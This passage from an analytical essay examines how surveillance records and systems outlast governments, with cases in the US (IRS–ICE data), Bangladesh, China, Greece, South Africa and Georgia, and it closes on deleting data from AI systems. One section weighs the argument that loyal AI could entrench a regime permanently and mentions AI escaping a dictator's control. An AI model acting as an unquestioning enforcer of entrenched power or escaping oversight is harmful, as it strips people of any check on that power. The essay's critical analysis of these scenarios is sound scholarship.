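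The law also requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address. The IRS checked only that the address included a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postcode. In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some requests had contained entries such as "Unknown Address". It estimated that these made up less than 5 percent of the addresses it disclosed, or up to about 2,400 people. Later that month District Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly observed that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address, as Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses* reports.

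The government argues that the IRS must hand over a taxpayer's address whenever it gets a valid request, without a court order, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The argument relies on an exception in the tax code that lets federal agencies obtain some information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The exception does not cover "taxpayer return information", but for this purpose that term excludes a taxpayer's identity, which includes a mailing address. The provision also uses the words "shall disclose", which the government reads as a requirement.

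Immigrant and taxpayer groups argued that Congress never meant the exception to cover requests that sought only addresses, let alone a million of them. They also pointed out that the law limits disclosure to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, but a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. The government replied that an official could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level look at agency data.

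The federal appeals court in Washington has ruled for each side once. In February 2026 it refused to block the agreement itself, because it found the definition "crystal clear" and saw nothing in the law against large requests. In September it upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order blocking the procedure the IRS had used. That procedure neither required ICE to provide a real address nor limited the recipients to people working on each case. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges also warned IRS staff of civil and criminal penalties for willful violations.

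The two rulings are consistent because the first concerned the written agreement and the second concerned what the agencies did. Under both rulings, ICE can still legally get addresses if it sends a complete request for each person and names the investigators. Preparing 1.28 million such requests would take far more work than sending one file.

In February 2026, a court in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent department from viewing, copying or using the addresses that ICE already had. The government appealed, and at a hearing on 7 October the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

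The administration has had more success obtaining data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency* notes that the government had explicitly told enrollees it would not use their information for immigration enforcement. In 2025 ICE withdrew its policy against using health data, and California and other states sued.

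In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed ICE to receive some Medicaid data because Congress had clearly entitled the immigration authorities to certain information from other agencies, according to CBS News' *ICE can access some Medicaid information for deportation efforts after court ruling*. ICE could receive data on people living in the country illegally, including their addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and immigration status. He blocked wider sharing because the government had not made clear what else it wanted or why, according to Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025). In September 2026 he ruled that ICE could not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

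The promise to Medicaid enrollees did not stop the sharing, and the files on applicants for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) are even more sensitive. The programme, which began in 2012, gives people who arrived illegally as children temporary protection from deportation. Applicants must show that they have no lawful immigration status, so every complete application is also a signed admission that the applicant could be deported. The government has granted DACA to more than 800,000 people.

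The government first said it would protect DACA applicants' information from the enforcement agencies. In September 2017, during Trump's first term, it promised in official guidance only that it would not "proactively" provide the information to ICE, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues guidelines that information on DACA recipients will not be proactively provided to ICE*. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center notes that the application form's instructions still include the older promise, with exceptions for fraud, crime and national security.

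The Code of Federal Regulations' *Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals* (2022) also bars the Department of Homeland Security, with exceptions, from using a DACA application to start deportation proceedings against the applicant, but it gives applicants no rights they can enforce in court. Migrant Insider's *Angus King Moves to Block ICE from Accessing DACA Data* reports that a group of senators proposed a law in 2025 to bar ICE from accessing the data.

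ICE arrested 270 DACA recipients in 2025, according to figures collected in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Detentions of DACA recipients show they're not shielded from Trump's mass deportations*. The figures don't include how ICE found them, and agents arrested at least one man at a routine appointment with immigration officials. *DACA Information Sharing*, an earlier audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, found that the agency holding the applications rarely shared them with enforcement agencies. It is reasonable to fear that enforcement agencies will reuse the application data, but these arrests don't show that they have.

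The evidence from the United States is far better than the evidence from Libya or Afghanistan, largely because people could sue. The lawsuits revealed the number of requests and matches, and produced a sworn admission of error. The figures cover the addresses ICE received, but not how many people it arrested as a result.

### What made reuse easy

Four things made reuse easier in these cases: a field that marked the group the new rulers were looking for, an index that covered everyone, equipment that still worked and staff who stayed.

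| Case | Field marking the group | Central index | Working equipment | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Jewish grandparents, added in 1941 | National index of Jews | Paper cards and typewriters | Dutch officials stayed |
| Libya | Not needed for new interceptions | State control of the networks | Reportedly restarted | Disputed |
| Afghanistan | A job in the army, police or courts | Several separate systems | Captured scanners, with access to servers uncertain | Some faced coercion |
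| United States | Immigration status | None, but agencies share identity numbers | All of it | Most stayed |

Leaving a sensitive question off a form gives limited protection, because a later government can ask it. The Dutch register didn't record people's grandparents, but the Germans got that information within weeks by ordering people to supply it. Omitting the question is still worthwhile, since it forces a hostile government to ask openly and gives people a chance to lie, as the Afghan judges did. But it works badly if people trust the authorities or fear the penalty for refusing, and it doesn't help with a payroll, where being listed reveals a person's job.

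A central index is also less necessary than it used to be. The Dutch inspectorate had to build one by hand before the Germans could select people from the whole country. ICE and the IRS had separate databases, but software could match their records because both contained names and Social Security or other taxpayer numbers. Keeping databases separate offers limited protection if they identify a person by the same number.

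Equipment mattered most in Libya, where the new rulers wanted to listen to current conversations. It mattered less in the Netherlands, where the records were on cards that anyone who could read could use. Afghan data fall somewhere in between, because using a fingerprint database at a checkpoint requires a scanner and either a connection to the database or a local copy.

Staff were important in every case, though for different reasons. In the Netherlands they did the work, and *The administrative concealment of the fate of the persecuted Jews* (2022) examines how accurately and willingly each agency did it. In Libya the intelligence service said its lack of trained staff proved that it could not be listening. The Afghan company's refusal shows that technicians can obstruct new rulers, at considerable risk to themselves.

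The IRS case suggests that this obstacle is getting weaker. Officials resigned over the agreement, but the IRS still gave ICE the addresses. The appeals court noted that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without individual checks. Lentz's inspectorate needed months and 25 borrowed typists to index about 160,000 people, and a few dozen reluctant clerks could have slowed the work. ICE's request covered eight times as many people, but the IRS did not need a clerk to read each record.

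## Why do new governments keep the surveillance systems they inherit?

Lock-in means that a surveillance system, or the regime running it, has become very hard to remove. After a government falls, its enemies can go on using the phone-tapping centre it built, as they reportedly did with Gaddafi's equipment in Libya. Surveillance can also keep a regime in power by stopping anyone from organising against it. The evidence that surveillance systems outlast regimes is much stronger than the evidence that they keep regimes in power.

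### Bangladesh's phone-tapping centre

Bangladesh is a useful recent case because its new rulers publicly proposed to abolish the surveillance system they had inherited. In August 2024 a mass uprising drove out Sheikh Hasina's Awami League government, which left behind the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC), an agency that could tap any mobile phone in the country. *COI Query Response Q21 Bangladesh Surveillance of Protesters* (2025), published by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites the UN human rights office's finding that the NTMC led the country's surveillance. It also reports that the state collected bank and phone records and ran face recognition on street cameras.

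A year after Hasina's fall, people still suspected the state was listening, according to Channel i Online's *Is the government still eavesdropping on citizens' phones?* (2025). In November 2025 the interim government published a draft law to abolish the NTMC. Dhaka Tribune's *Govt moves to abolish NTMC, outlaw internet shutdowns* (2025) quoted a senior official as saying the draft removed "the concept of surveillance altogether".

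The security agencies objected. Khan's *Officials debate abolishing NTMC* describes a home ministry meeting on the draft, where nearly all of the more than 15 officers from different forces wanted to keep the centre in some form. One agency head asked how to get a court order at "2:00am in a national-security emergency". Another said officers often needed immediate intelligence to intercept drugs and smuggled goods.

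Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, the official responsible for telecoms, wanted to close the NTMC and require court approval for every wiretap. He pointed out that its former chief was under arrest for crimes against humanity. The home adviser, who ran the ministry, tended to side with the officers.

The officers had a point about the danger. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*, which is highly critical of the government's new laws, also describes violent attacks on political leaders, journalists and news outlets at the time. But some countries already have a fairly simple solution for officers who need a tap at 2am, which is to let them start it in an emergency and ask a judge to approve it afterwards. The emergency justifies this fast procedure much more than it justifies a centre that can tap every phone without a court.

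Ministers who have just taken over are badly placed to make that distinction, because the people who know what would go wrong without the system are mostly the people who run it. A minister who closes the centre may also be blamed for the next bombing, while few voters will ever hear about wiretaps that a minister allowed to continue.

In December 2025 the interim cabinet approved a final text. The Daily Ittefaq's *Govt ends NTMC, tightens phone tapping rules* (2025) reported that the text dissolved the NTMC and created a Centre for Information Support, which would need approval from a "quasi-judicial council" before intercepting any communications. The Global Network Initiative instead cites reports that the government had abandoned its plan to dissolve the NTMC. Both sources agree that a new body will have the power to intercept communications.

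The home secretary chairs the council, and its other members are senior officials from the law ministry and the armed forces. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Oversight Without Independence*, the new centre belongs to the home ministry, so the ministry that does the tapping also leads the body that approves it.

### Laws, rivals and vendors

A surveillance agency with legal powers, staff and a budget continues by default, and a new government must use time and political support to stop it. Bangladesh's interim government rewrote several laws, but the Global Network Initiative argues that the new versions largely reproduce the centralised model of earlier governments. The new data protection ordinance, for instance, lets the state process personal data on broad grounds such as public order, and exempts much of the administration from its transparency rules.

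An elected government led by the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), the Awami League's old rival, took over in 2026. That November, in Access Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh*, a group of organisations urged the government to restore safeguards that had been "stripped away".

New rulers may also want the system for use against their opponents. It can reveal a rival's plans and uncover secrets that the government can use to threaten the rival or to bargain for keeping old files closed. Governments rarely admit to this motive, so the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Bangladesh's interim government effectively banned the Awami League and restricted the circulation of its content, according to an analysis from the University of Washington. This shows that the government was willing to use state power against the party, but not that anyone tapped the party's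 phones.

Bangladesh's Awami League now complains about powers much like those it used to hold. In its paper *Cyber Security (Amendment) Act 2026*, the party objects that a BNP bill would let officials block online content without a court's prior approval and imprison people for up to ten years for spreading "rumours". The party is not a neutral source, and it concedes that its own 2023 cyber law drew intense criticism. But it quotes Transparency International Bangladesh, an anti-corruption group, which warned that the bill could lead to unchecked surveillance.

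Money already spent can also make a government reluctant to switch a system off. DigiBanglaTech's *Surveillance and Sovereignty* counts more than 160 surveillance technologies that Bangladesh imported between 2015 and 2025, for over $190 million. Keeping the equipment will not bring that money back, so the past spending should not affect the decision, although officials who approved the purchases may not want to write them off. The total is only about a dollar per inhabitant, so a later government could easily afford to buy it all again.

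Dependence on a vendor is a better reason to keep a system, because leaving the vendor is difficult. Officers learn one company's software, and other agencies connect their databases to it. A new government may want to stop the police from searching for protesters, but may be unable to remove that function without also losing the one that finds stolen cars.

Such contracts can last a long time. Britain launched its Police National Computer in 1974 and has kept it through four changes of governing party. State of Surveillance's *Daily Surveillance Briefing, November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the Home Office has extended Fujitsu's contract for the system and published the notice seven months after payments began. Anyone who wanted to argue for a replacement learned about the extension too late to prevent it.

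The six systems that Sania and colleagues compared are consistent with this explanation. Public bodies built two of them themselves, and those are the only two that have closed or reportedly gone out of use. This is weak evidence, because there are only six cases and the reported reasons for stopping were poor test results and international pressure.

### When keeping the system pays

A government that keeps a surveillance system risks leaving it to its opponents. The model below illustrates that choice, and its numbers are invented.

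Suppose a government gains B from the system if it stays in office. It loses power with probability p, and its rivals then use the system against it, at a cost of C. If it dismantles the system, it gets neither the benefit nor the cost. It should therefore keep the system if

(1 − p)B > pC

If being spied on is three times as bad as spying is useful, then B = 1 and C = 3, and the government keeps the system if p, its chance of losing power, is below 0.25. It should therefore keep the system if that chance is one in five and dismantle it if the chance is one in three.

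This assumes that a dismantled system stays dismantled. If rivals could rebuild it with probability r, a government that gets rid of it still faces an expected cost of prC. Dismantling saves it only the rest, so the condition becomes

(1 − p)B > pC(1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Cheap rebuilding therefore weakens the case for dismantling.

We can include vendor dependence in the same model by adding a cost, D, to the left-hand side. The government pays D if it dismantles the system, for example to buy new software for ordinary policing. The table shows the chance of losing power below which the government keeps the system when B = 1 and C = 3.

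| Chance that rivals rebuild (r) | No cost of leaving | Cost of leaving, D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | Always keeps it |

Rebuilding a dismantled system is probably getting easier. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) points out that the Stasi needed an enormous staff, whereas a government today can buy the technology and train a small group of officials to use it, often with Chinese help. By 2020, the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes. But a rebuilt system takes time to install and starts without the old records, so dismantling still has some benefit even when r is high.

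The model also includes only the government and its rivals. Much of the harm from surveillance falls on ordinary people, whoever is in power, so a choice that is sensible for the government can still be bad for the country.

Bangladesh shows another weakness of the model. The interim government knew that it would soon leave office, so p was close to 1 and the model predicts that it would want to dismantle the system. Taiyeb did want to, but the officers at the meeting could expect to keep their jobs whoever won the election, so their own p was close to 0. They would keep most of the benefit of the system and suffer little of the harm.

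Finally, the model treats p as fixed, but a government may believe that surveillance makes it less likely to lose power. With B = 1, C = 3 and no rebuilding, a government with a 30 percent chance of losing power should dismantle the system. If the system cuts that chance to 20 percent, the government should keep it.

### Does surveillance keep regimes in power?

For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, along with nearly three million government contracts. Of the contracts, 28,023 were between security agencies and companies that make face recognition.

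Local authorities bought more face recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), its security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (Hamid, 2026) describes what may be a similar pattern across the Middle East and North Africa, where governments built up their surveillance after the uprisings of 2011.

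It was harder to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protest. The researchers used the weather instead, because the police do not control it. Some kinds of weather make unrest more likely, especially on days when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. They tested whether this weather raised unrest less in prefectures that had already bought more face recognition.

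In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI)

Here "AI" is the amount of face recognition that local security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. The full version also adjusts for lasting differences between prefectures, changes over time and local conditions such as GDP. In the first reported version, a is about 0.92 and c is about −0.23, so one standard deviation more AI reduces the effect of the weather by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. The estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about a half.

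Face recognition combined with high-resolution cameras had a larger effect, while the researchers could detect no effect from cameras alone. They also checked face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services, and found no clear effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that the results simply reflect well-run places buying more software and having fewer protests.

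The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after winning its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. It was also three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest could therefore lead to better surveillance software, which Chinese police would use against later unrest and foreign governments could buy. In the model, those exports raise r in other countries.

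Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their study also measures local unrest, and most local protests don't threaten the national government, so preventing a quarter of them might do little to prolong the regime.

Frantz and colleagues studied survival directly, using an index of experts' ratings of six practices in dictatorships, such as censoring social media and shutting down the internet. Only one of the six, monitoring social media, is surveillance, so the index is a rough guide to the effects of a camera network.

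The average dictatorship in the sample had a 3.7 percent chance of collapsing in a given year. For a regime that scored one point higher on the index (a little more than one standard deviation), the chance was about 1.3 percentage points lower. If that difference held for ten years, it would raise the regime's chance of surviving the decade from 69 to 78 percent.

The link between digital repression and regime survival comes from comparing different regimes, and strong regimes may simply be better at both censorship and survival. Within each regime over time, more digital repression made almost no difference to the risk of collapse. The comparison between regimes was also not statistically significant under two other methods. The evidence that digital repression reduces protest was stronger. A one-point rise on the index within a regime cut the yearly chance of a protest by four to six percentage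 points, from a baseline of 58 percent.

Digital repression does not always keep a dictatorship in power. Tunisia's regime had the third-highest average digital repression score in the study, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan and well ahead of China, but protesters overthrew it in 2011. The experts then recorded a large drop in digital repression, which suggests that new rulers can stop using at least some of the tools they inherit.

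### The argument for permanent rule

These studies cover technology that is already old. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what might follow if AI progress became extremely fast, and argues that it could let a regime entrench itself and last for an extremely long time. It refers readers to an essay by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman for the best extended discussion. The argument has four main premises:

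1. AI could find dissenters by processing vast amounts of data and detecting lies.
2. AI supporters would stay loyal permanently, which human supporters do not.
3. AI would let rulers make commitments that nobody could later undo.
4. A global government would have no competing states.

Each premise removes one way regimes have ended. Surveillance stops protesters and plotters, loyal AI removes the risk that soldiers will change sides, binding commitments prevent successors from making reforms, and a global government has no foreign rivals.

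The Chinese study gives some support to the premise about surveillance, but better surveillance doesn't always help the government. In the mathematical model in Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, citizens expect a well-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can frighten them. But if they also have public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and give them more reason to act. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Norwegian peace research institute PRIO, similarly suggests that tools of control may create the discontent they are supposed to suppress.

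I think the argument depends most on AI being loyal. A government that can rely on machines to guard its buildings and arrest its opponents has much less to fear from a mutiny. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian rulers would not get this loyalty, because autonomous AI would develop unpredictably and, unlike a human official, would not respond to threats. It adds that AI would put many people out of work, leaving the regime with more disaffected citizens.

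This is a good objection to the idea that permanent loyalty would come easily. It is weaker if developers learn to make AI reliably obedient, since a dictator could probably use the same methods. An AI that escaped a dictator's control would not necessarily help the dictator's subjects.

Binding commitments depend on loyal AI too, because something has to enforce them after the rulers who made them are dead. These commitments could also make a regime more fragile. Frantz and colleagues describe how authoritarian rule has adapted over time, with dictators learning first to hold elections and later to use the internet. A regime that could not change its own rules might not have survived either development.

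No global government exists, so that premise is the furthest from being true. A single country might manage without one by irrevocably committing to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction, an option *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers. That might deter an invasion, but it would not stop the country from falling behind its rivals economically.

The regime would also have to be far more secure than any in the evidence so far. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07 percent, roughly a fiftieth of the average in Frantz and colleagues' data. Their most favourable estimate is that digital repression cuts the risk by about a third. Existing studies therefore offer the argument little support, though they don't refute it, because it concerns much more powerful technology.

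### What the Stasi's information could not do

East Germany is the best example of a regime that surveillance alone could not save. The Stasi's information system worked until the end, and its informants had infiltrated the new opposition movements. Yet, as Jedlitschka notes, more than forty years of almost unrestrained power ended in less than four months. The speed stunned Stasi officers as much as everyone else.

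The leadership did not turn this information into effective action. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Police and soldiers were waiting, but the leaders in Berlin did not give local commanders a decision in time, and the forces held back. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Better files on the marchers would not have solved these problems.

The march also weakened the fear that the Stasi relied on. Jedlitschka argues that the Stasi's power rested on a myth that it was everywhere and could do anything, which kept most people obedient. After Leipzig, anyone in the country could learn that tens of thousands had defied the state and gone home unharmed.

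If machines run by loyal AI had guarded the streets of Leipzig, the leaders would not have needed to worry whether young conscripts would fire on their neighbours. They would still have had to decide whether to give the order, unless they had left that decision to the machines as well.

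## Does destroying the records protect people?

A new government can destroy surveillance records if it does not trust itself or its successors with them. Destroying them protects people from later misuse only if no other copy survives. It also removes evidence that victims may need, and the officials who carry it out often have something to hide.

Greece, South Africa and Georgia all destroyed records on a large scale between 1989 and 2014, with very different results. AI systems make records harder to destroy completely because they spread information about each person across backups, templates, scores and trained models.

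### The arguments

The main argument for destruction is that it doesn't depend on the good behaviour of later governments. A law that closes the files for fifty years works only if every government in those fifty years obeys it. Once the files are gone, nobody can use them to find opponents or blackmail a minister. The Dutch resistance attacked Amsterdam's population registry in 1943 for much the same reason.

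Destruction also restores some privacy. Even a careful archive like Germany's must have officials read people's secrets to black them out. And some governments have hoped that burning the files in public would help former enemies live together.

The first argument against destroying the records is that people may need them as evidence. Dorota needs the search log against the officer who beat her, and someone who lost a job because of an informant's report may need that report to claim compensation. According to the Bundesarchiv, pages that Stasi officers tore up and archivists rebuilt have already helped to rehabilitate people and confirm who informed on them.

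Another objection is that the culprits usually get to the files first and choose which ones to destroy. Copies can also survive. East Germany erased its computer tapes while the CIA held an index of East Germany's foreign spies. Destroying the official file can make a stolen copy more powerful, because nobody can then check whether the thief has altered the copy.

### Greece burns its police files

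Greek police began keeping files on ordinary citizens in the 1920s and continued through a civil war and a military dictatorship that ended in 1974. *Renegotiations of Twentieth-Century History*, a study of access to Greek archives, describes files on people's politics, religion, families and work, based on details from informants across the country. From the civil war onwards, Greeks needed a "loyalty certificate" to get a public job, a driving licence or a passport, so a bad file could prevent someone from getting any of these.

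In August 1989 a Greek coalition of conservatives and communists burned police files on citizens' politics in the furnaces of a steelworks near Athens, to mark forty years since the end of the civil war. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported 17 million files, in a country of just over ten million people. The police had kept files on the dead, and more than one file on some of the living. George Falireas, a civil war veteran, said that his record as a leftist had haunted him all his life and that he now felt free, according to Los Angeles Times' *Greece Burns Secret Files Kept 40 Years on Politics of Private Citizens*.

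Many historians wanted the government to lock the files away for as long as necessary. They argued that burning them broke the law on public archives, but much of the public doubted that any government would leave the files unused. The government's spokesman said that the socialist party, PASOK, had kept adding to them while it was in power, from 1982 to 1987. PASOK opposed the burning, so its rivals had a motive to accuse it. If the accusation was true, an elected government had gone on using the dictatorship's files, which is a good reason not to rely on locking such files away.

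Burning the Greek files seems to have prevented their reuse. Neither *Renegotiations of Twentieth-Century History* nor a later account in Eurozine reports that anyone used the files against the people in them after the burning. But Greek democracy was becoming more stable anyway, so the files might have done little harm if they had survived.

Destroying the files kept people from finding out what the police had written about them. In 1981 the historian Leonidas Kallivretakis, who had been a student activist against the dictatorship, asked for his file. Officials let him see part of it briefly, in a minister's office with a police escort. Most Greeks never saw even that, and someone who suspected that a neighbour had made them lose a job can no longer find out.

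The government also kept about 2,000 files on well-known politicians and activists because of their "special historical interest". It never explained how it chose them, and it later extended their closure by twenty years. These are probably the files a blackmailer would most want, so burning other files did little to protect the people most at risk.

More than twenty years later, many Greeks still believed that someone had hidden copies. No copies have surfaced, but other surveillance papers survived. To Vima reports that the national intelligence service has released 123 documents from the 1950s, some about Greeks abroad whom it suspected of communist links. The burning had covered the police files but not that agency's archive.

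The burning also did not stop new surveillance. Authorised wiretaps rose from 4,871 in 2015 to 15,475 in 2021, and journalists found that illegal spyware called Predator had infected a reporter's phone. Eurozine argues that destroying the files did not change the security agencies' habits. The 1989 fire can't fairly be blamed for spyware three decades later, but it did not end political surveillance as some people had hoped.

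### South Africa's old rulers choose what burns

The Greek government that burned the files included people the police had spied on, whereas South Africa's apartheid government burned its own files. It legalised the opposition in February 1990 and negotiated with it until the first democratic election in April 1994, which gave the security services four years to prepare.

The fullest account is *The Destruction of Records*, a chapter of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's report on apartheid's crimes. South African law made it an offence to destroy state records without the director of archives' permission. But in 1991 journalists learned that the National Intelligence Service had destroyed a recording of a meeting between Nelson Mandela and President P. W. Botha. The government's lawyers defended this by arguing that the law didn't cover "sensitive" records, because they were by their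 nature not archives. Under that interpretation, any agency could call a record sensitive and destroy it without asking the archivists.

In March 1992 South Africa's security police received an order to destroy all their operational records, including paper, microfilm, the computer database and any documents showing that the records had existed. In 1993 the headquarters of the National Intelligence Service destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm in six to eight months, partly in a steelworks furnace in Pretoria. In June of that year the Cabinet approved guidelines that let every department do the same.

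Brian Currin, a South African human rights lawyer, took the government to court and won a settlement in September 1993. The government agreed that departments could not ignore the archives law merely because a record was classified. It then found other legal grounds for destroying records, and the National Intelligence Service kept doing so until late 1994, months after the new government had taken office.

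In its guidelines, the Cabinet denied any intention of "shielding against mere political embarrassment". But the NIS, in its internal guidelines, told staff to destroy information that could embarrass the service or the government, or to keep it where they could destroy it quickly.

The Cabinet paper also made a good case against destruction. It warned that gaps in the records would arouse suspicion, that some people already held private copies for their own purposes, and that exposing a forgery might require the original. Officials had indeed been taking files home as "insurance policies", and in 1997 intelligence officers found trunks of documents about the old chemical and biological weapons programme. Its former head, Wouter Basson, had left them at a former colleague's premises.

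The Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that the aim of destroying the records was to keep apartheid's secrets from the new government, and that the Cabinet had explicitly approved this from at least 1993. It thought the destruction had probably undermined its investigations more than any other single factor. The security police also appear to have destroyed everything they had confiscated from opponents of apartheid, which the commission thought might have been the country's richest record of the struggle.

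The destruction protected informants, which mattered in a country with so much political violence. The commission accepted that the government wanted to protect its sources but found that the destruction went far beyond what this required. A victim whose file was burned was also safer from anyone who might have misused it. But the new government was led by people the apartheid police had spied on, so most victims had more to gain from keeping the files as evidence than from having them destroyed.

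When records survived, it was often because somebody had ignored or overlooked an order to destroy them. Investigators found eleven backup tapes of the security police's database, seven of them readable. Three police offices had kept lists of the files they sent away for destruction. The justice department's security directorate ignored the 1993 guidelines and kept its files on individuals, which dated back to 1949.

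The new government's own intelligence agency, which had absorbed the services of both sides, also destroyed records from the former "homelands", the territories apartheid had set aside for black South Africans. It continued until November 1996, by which time the government had twice banned such destruction. The officials involved estimated that they had kept about 5 percent of the records they reviewed, but inspectors thought the true figure was far lower.

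### Georgia shreds the tapes

Georgian Dream, the coalition that won power in Georgia's October 2012 election, inherited an interior ministry archive of about 26,000 illegal recordings. Civil Georgia's *Secret Recordings of Private Lives, Stored in Interior Ministry, Destroyed* (2013) reports that most of them captured politicians, journalists and activists in meetings and conversations, while others showed the torture of detainees. A small share showed people having sex in hotel rooms and elsewhere, and were apparently made so that officials could blackmail them.

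The sex tapes may be the strongest case for destruction. Their victims gained nothing from a permanent archive, and a single leak could ruin them in a socially conservative country. The ministry had also shown that it couldn't be trusted to guard the tapes. In May 2013, while it still held all of them, prosecutors charged the new government's first deputy interior minister over the leak of one. The video purportedly showed a man who had accused him of corruption. The deputy minister received a suspended one-year sentence, according to Civil Georgia's *Outcry Over Privacy Issues After Sex Tape Leak* (2016).

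Thomas Hammarberg, the EU's adviser in Georgia, recommended that a commission review the recordings for evidence before destroying them. If a victim's privacy conflicted with a prosecution, he wanted privacy to take priority (Georgia News, *Thomas Hammarberg recommends to destroy illegal recordings*, 2013).

On 5 September 2013, officials shredded up to 110 discs containing 181 hours of video in front of journalists and a commission of ministers, a judge, the public defender and civil society representatives. Two days earlier, a working group had picked three discs at random and confirmed that they held recordings of this kind, in versions edited to hide the people's identities.

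Three discs are a small sample. If somebody had replaced ten of the 110 with blanks and kept the originals, the chance of picking only genuine discs would have been

(100 × 99 × 98) ÷ (110 × 109 × 108) ≈ 0.75

So the check would have missed the theft three times out of four. Even checking all 110 would not have revealed whether someone had copied discs and put them back.

One member of the commission, Kakhi Kakhishvili, opposed destroying the recordings because prosecutors might need them. His objection was fair in principle, but parliament had already passed an amnesty covering the people involved in the illegal filming, so the recordings had lost much of their value as evidence.

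The sorting also missed some recordings. According to Robakidze, the data protection inspector said in January 2014 that the remaining files contained more intimate footage. Agenda.ge's *Secret recordings of Georgian citizens destroyed* (2014) reports that officials then destroyed another 45 discs and two hard drives, and gave 590 discs to prosecutors. Separating the footage was sensible, because a recording of torture is evidence of a serious crime and a film of two people in a hotel room usually isn't.

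In March 2016 someone posted three sex tapes online and threatened to release more. Prosecutors said none was recorded after the change of government, according to DFWatch. A senior counterintelligence official suggested that copies got out during the three weeks between the 2012 election and when the new government was formed. In early 2019 a video of Eka Beselia, a member of parliament who had fallen out with Georgian Dream's leaders, appeared online. She said it was also recorded before 2012.

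Nobody has established who kept the copies. Lomsadze reports in *Georgia's sex-tapes politics returns* that some people suspect Georgian Dream, because most of the women in the videos had criticised the party. But on the day of the shredding, the interior minister warned that former officials probably had their own copies.

The shredding removed a copy that current officials could easily reach and may have prevented some leaks, but it did not end the blackmail. If the files leaked in September 2021 are genuine, the state also kept collecting records. OC Media's *Leaked 'kompromat' against the clergy rocks Georgia* (2021) describes the leaked files as surveillance files produced since 2014, mostly on hundreds of religious figures. OCCRP's *Files Show Georgian Security Service Spied on Diplomats, Journalists, Clerics* (2021) reported about 3,000 files, including records of journalists' conversations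 with their sources.

### What an AI system leaves to erase

Georgia's commission had discs it could count, but if Dorota's new government wanted to erase everything the old one held on her, it would first have to find out where the information was.

| What to erase | Where Dorota's data might be | How they could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Main store | Footage, matches and search logs on police servers | Deleted files can stay on a disk until new data overwrite them |
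| Backups | Older copies in another building or a cloud | An engineer restores a backup after a fault |
| Partner and vendor copies | Other agencies, software companies, watchlists in police vehicles | The holder refuses, or has lost track of the copy |
| Templates | The face search index and portable devices | Software computes new ones from any clear photograph |
| Derived data | Her risk score, her link to Pavel, reports that mention them | Software recomputes them from whatever records remain |
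| Trained models | Weights that developers adjusted using her footage | Deleting the footage leaves the weights as they were |

Some of these deletions are easy to undo. A country that issues identity cards will always have photographs it can use to make new templates, so deleting the old ones won't permanently stop it from recognising Dorota. But it can permanently delete the record of where she went, because software can't recompute that once the footage, templates and matches are all gone.

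Derived data also often spread beyond the system that produced them. An officer may have pasted Dorota's score of 71 into an email, or a housing office may have turned her down because of it. Deleting the score then leaves the refusal in place and removes the only explanation for it.

Backups prolong the danger, but they also preserve evidence, as the seven readable tapes in South Africa showed. Both a government that wanted to protect Dorota and a police chief who wanted to protect himself would have to destroy the backups.

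### Destroying the key

Tracking down every backup is slow work. Cryptographic erasure avoids some of it by making encrypted data unreadable, which requires destroying every copy of their key. In Dorota's case it would work like this:

1. When the police set up the database, their software picks a random number 256 bits long, called the data key.
2. The software encrypts every record with that key before writing it to disk, so the disks and their backups contain only scrambled data.
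3. A tamper-resistant device encrypts the data key with another key, the master key, which never leaves the device in readable form.
4. To erase the database, an administrator orders the device to destroy the master key, and clears any readable copy of the data key from the servers' memory.

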